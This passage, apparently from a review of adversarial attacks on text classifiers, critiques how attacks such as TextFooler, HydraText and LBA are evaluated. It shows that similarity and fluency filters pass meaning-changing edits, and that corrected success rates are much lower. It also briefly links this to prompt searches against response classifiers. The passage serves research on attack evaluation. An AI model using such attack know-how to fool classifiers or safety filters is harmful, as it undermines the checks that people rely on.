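Better similarity models are an obvious remedy, but their benchmark results may not carry over to adversarial text. Morris and colleagues cite correlations with human ratings of 0.78 for the encoder in TextFooler and 0.87 for a version of BERT trained to judge similarity, both from a standard benchmark of sentence pairs. A trained measure can still fail badly on pairs that a search selected for fooling a classifier. BLEURT, for example, gave a score of 0.84 to mostly invalid texts.

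Fluency is another candidate, and Liu and colleagues suggest adding it to HydraText as an objective. LBA already includes it in a weighted score that gives half the weight to reducing the number of changed words, a quarter to semantic similarity, 15% to grammar and 10% to perplexity. LBA's texts had the highest human accuracy and lower perplexity than those of the other label-only attacks. However, its ablation tests all four terms together, so the contribution of fluency is unknown.

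Measuring fluency is not enough to tell whether an edit preserves meaning. For example, TextFooler changed "a story powerful enough" to "a story pompous enough", which reads as smoothly but turns praise into criticism.

Correcting the success rate is a more reliable remedy. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) estimates a "real" success rate, which counts only texts that human annotators say keep their meaning. The HydraText study allows a similar estimate based on labels. On MR, the label-only genetic attack succeeded on 89.1% of texts and the particle swarm on 84.6%. Multiplying each rate by that attack's share of valid texts gives about 56% for both, so the genetic attack's lead disappears.

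In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people wrote word-level attacks themselves and succeeded 49% of the time when they had to preserve the sentiment and keep the text natural. Valid attacks are therefore possible but hard to write, so when an automatic attack succeeds much more often, it is worth checking whether its texts are valid.

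### Stronger search and imperfect filters

A filter that is usually right can still let through mostly invalid successes. Suppose 95% of the edits it accepts keep the meaning, and these fool the target model 1% of the time. The other 5% change the meaning and flip the label 60% of the time, often correctly. The share of successful texts with a changed meaning is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.60}{0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 76\%$$

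If the model becomes more robust, so that faithful edits fool it only 0.2% of the time, this share rises to 94%. That may partly explain why the texts from Fazla and colleagues did so badly, since nearly all the rated ones targeted an adversarially trained model.

More queries can make the problem worse. If a text has no valid adversarial version, a search can succeed only by finding an edit that the filter wrongly accepts, and a longer search has more chances to find one. The prompt searches in the earlier section have the same problem with errors in their response classifiers.

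A stronger search does not always produce worse texts. Under the strict limits that Morris and colleagues set, workers gave the genetic search's texts an average meaning rating of 4.11, compared with 4.06 for the greedy search, which takes far less computation. Workers were also slightly less accurate at spotting which texts a computer had altered when the genetic search made the changes, at 56.9% compared with 58.8%.
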